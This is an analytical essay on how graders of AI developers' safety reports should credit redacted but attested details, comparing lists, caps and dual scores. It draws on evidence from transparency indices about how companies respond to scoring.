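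| Credit for an attested detail | Gain from attesting | Harmless design (gain from publishing: 0.6) | Dangerous prompts (gain from publishing: 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Attests | Attests |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | Publishes | Attests |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Publishes | Publishes |

Full credit keeps the harmless design from the public, but half credit leads the developer to publish the dangerous prompts, which is much worse. A credit of 0.75 gives the right result for both details, but a grader couldn't count on finding such a rate. In general, a developer publishes a detail if its loss from doing so is less than 1 − *a* + *k*, where *a* is the credit for an attestation and *k* is the burden of obtaining one. A single rate can separate the two details only if the developer minds the danger more than the loss of its secret. If the secret were worth 0.8 points and the danger only 0.5, every rate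 that kept the prompts private would keep the design private too.

The formula also shows that if attested content earns full credit, developers have less reason to publish as attestations become easier to get. A developer that has to hire a reviewer for each withheld passage has some reason to publish instead, since it would avoid paying the reviewer. METR's team at Anthropic already has broad access to the company's information, so confirming one more detail might take an hour. If an attestation takes almost no money or time, a developer gains nothing under this rule by publishing any detail it would even slightly prefer to keep private.

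### Lists, caps and separate scores

A rubric could avoid this problem by making credit depend on the kind of detail. It would list in advance the kinds that can earn full credit through an attestation, such as protocol steps and working methods for bypassing safeguards. Anything else would have to be public to earn credit. If one of the three attested items in the example were the design of an automated grader, the developer would score 65% instead of 70% and could recover the lost credit by publishing the design.

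A closed list would remove both the discretion STREAM gives developers and its protection for proprietary methods. A developer could still keep a trade secret but would lose one point in 20. More seriously, any list will miss new dangers, including details that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Graders could let developers propose additions before running a test, then apply each accepted addition to every developer.

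A cap is easier to administer than a list because nobody has to judge what is dangerous. If at most two attested items could earn credit, the example would again score 65%. But a list seems better for two reasons. A cap is hardest on developers with the most dangerous models, since they have the most to withhold. Once they reach it, they earn nothing for another hazardous detail unless they publish it. Other developers might treat the cap as an allowance and withhold two harmless items because they would lose no points.

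The grader could also report two scores, such as "55% public, 70% with attested content". Readers who want to know what they can examine themselves would use the first, and those more interested in whether the developer did the work would use the second. The 15-point gap shows how much of the second score depends on trusting reviewers. The main advantage over a compromise rate such as 0.75 is that a single score doesn't have to serve both groups.

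Reporting two scores doesn't remove the incentives, however, because developers will care most about the one that people quote. If journalists quote the attested score, developers face the same incentives as under full credit. If they quote the public score, a developer can still raise it by publishing something dangerous. The grader can reduce that pressure by also printing the highest public score a developer could reach safely. If two of the 20 items were on the hazard list, the maximum would be 90%, and readers would know not to expect 100%.

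### How each rule can fail

| Failure | Rule that encourages it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing dangerous detail to gain points | Little or no credit for attested content | Predicted |
| Dropping a sensitive test | An average over whichever tests the report includes | Predicted |
| Calling everything sensitive | Credit for bare claims, or removing sensitive items from the total | Predicted, though METR has found a wrong label |
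| Earning points with uninformative text | Loosely worded criteria | Observed |
| Refusing to take part | Leaving companies that refuse without a score | Observed, but the motive is unclear |

"Predicted" means the failure follows from the incentives, not that it is rare. The first two failures would be especially hard to detect, because a developer is unlikely to admit that it published a hazardous method to improve its grade, and a test that nobody ran or reported leaves no trace.

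The Transparency Index provides some reassurance about the first failure. One of its indicators covers how a company protects its model from theft, and a common worry is that disclosing this would help thieves. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to disclose this information for the first time. They think companies can give the required detail with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not answering other indicators, both answered this one. Pressure to publish therefore needn't lead to dangerous disclosures if the criterion requires a safe level of detail. The case doesn't show what companies would do if a criterion required too much.

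Dropping a test can raise a report's score even if nobody set out to reward it. Suppose a report covers five tests with 20 criteria each. Four earn 14 points each, and the fifth, which involves the most sensitive material, earns 8. The average is 64%, but it rises to 70% if the developer leaves out the fifth test. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this problem because they display the marks in a chart and don't calculate an overall percentage. A grader who wants a percentage can fix the list of threats in advance and give a zero for any threat without a test.

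There is little evidence that scoring rules lead developers to mislabel redactions. Anthropic mislabelled a redaction as intellectual property, but no points depended on that redaction, so the error doesn't show that graders give developers a reason to mislabel.

Scoring rules can reward uninformative text. In earlier editions of the Transparency Index, a company could earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues concluded that such points sometimes went to useless disclosures, including descriptions as broad as "text generation". They now ask which capabilities the company specifically trained the model to have. A rubric that gives credit for reasons or attestations will need similar tightening if developers learn to satisfy it with stock phrases.

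Companies can also avoid grading altogether. The number that submitted reports to the Transparency Index fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, and seven others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said its team was too busy.

None of the three stated reasons for refusing concerns the scoring rule. But a company that expects a low score is better off with no score, and a harsher rule would make refusing more attractive. Wan and colleagues partly solved this by scoring six companies anyway, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia received no score.

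### Do developers respond to grades at all?

All of these predictions assume that developers care about points. The most direct evidence that they do is how companies responded when Wan and colleagues sent them draft scores for 2025. In the following weeks, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and final scores averaged 9.7 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The rubric did not change, although a few of the score changes came from the graders applying it more consistently.

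Some of those corrections may have pointed the graders to information that was already public. The 2024 edition is better evidence that the public learned something, because every company assessed in both 2023 and 2024 published new information. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about six months.

Most of that gain had disappeared by 2025, although Stanford CRFM notes the average was still higher than in 2023. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Comparing companies' scores on those nine would be a fairer test of whether they had become more secretive.

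A high grade doesn't seem to motivate a company to keep it. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta lost 29 points in a single year even though it submitted its own report, while Anthropic, which had stopped submitting one, lost only five.

The AI Safety Index is weaker evidence either way, because laws were changing at the same time. Five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by the July 2026 edition, but the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching. Grades may have encouraged some of these improvements, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause development, even though the institute grades their frameworks.

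Some companies probably benefit much more than others from each point they score. IBM satisfied all 34 of the Transparency Index's indicators on the resources used to build a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. The three highest-scoring companies overall, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for this kind of information before they buy.

Incentives to publish also vary. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models can do, which help to sell the product. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. They also found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it. If the same is true of safety tests, scoring rules will have the least influence on these companies,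 even though their withheld content matters most.

None of this evidence shows how developers would respond to credit for attestations. A grader could find out by announcing the rule a year ahead and comparing each developer's disclosures before and after it takes effect. The grader would count the items that were published, attested, claimed to have been shared privately but not attested, or left out. If attested items increased while published ones fell, a reviewer could check whether the newly withheld details were dangerous.
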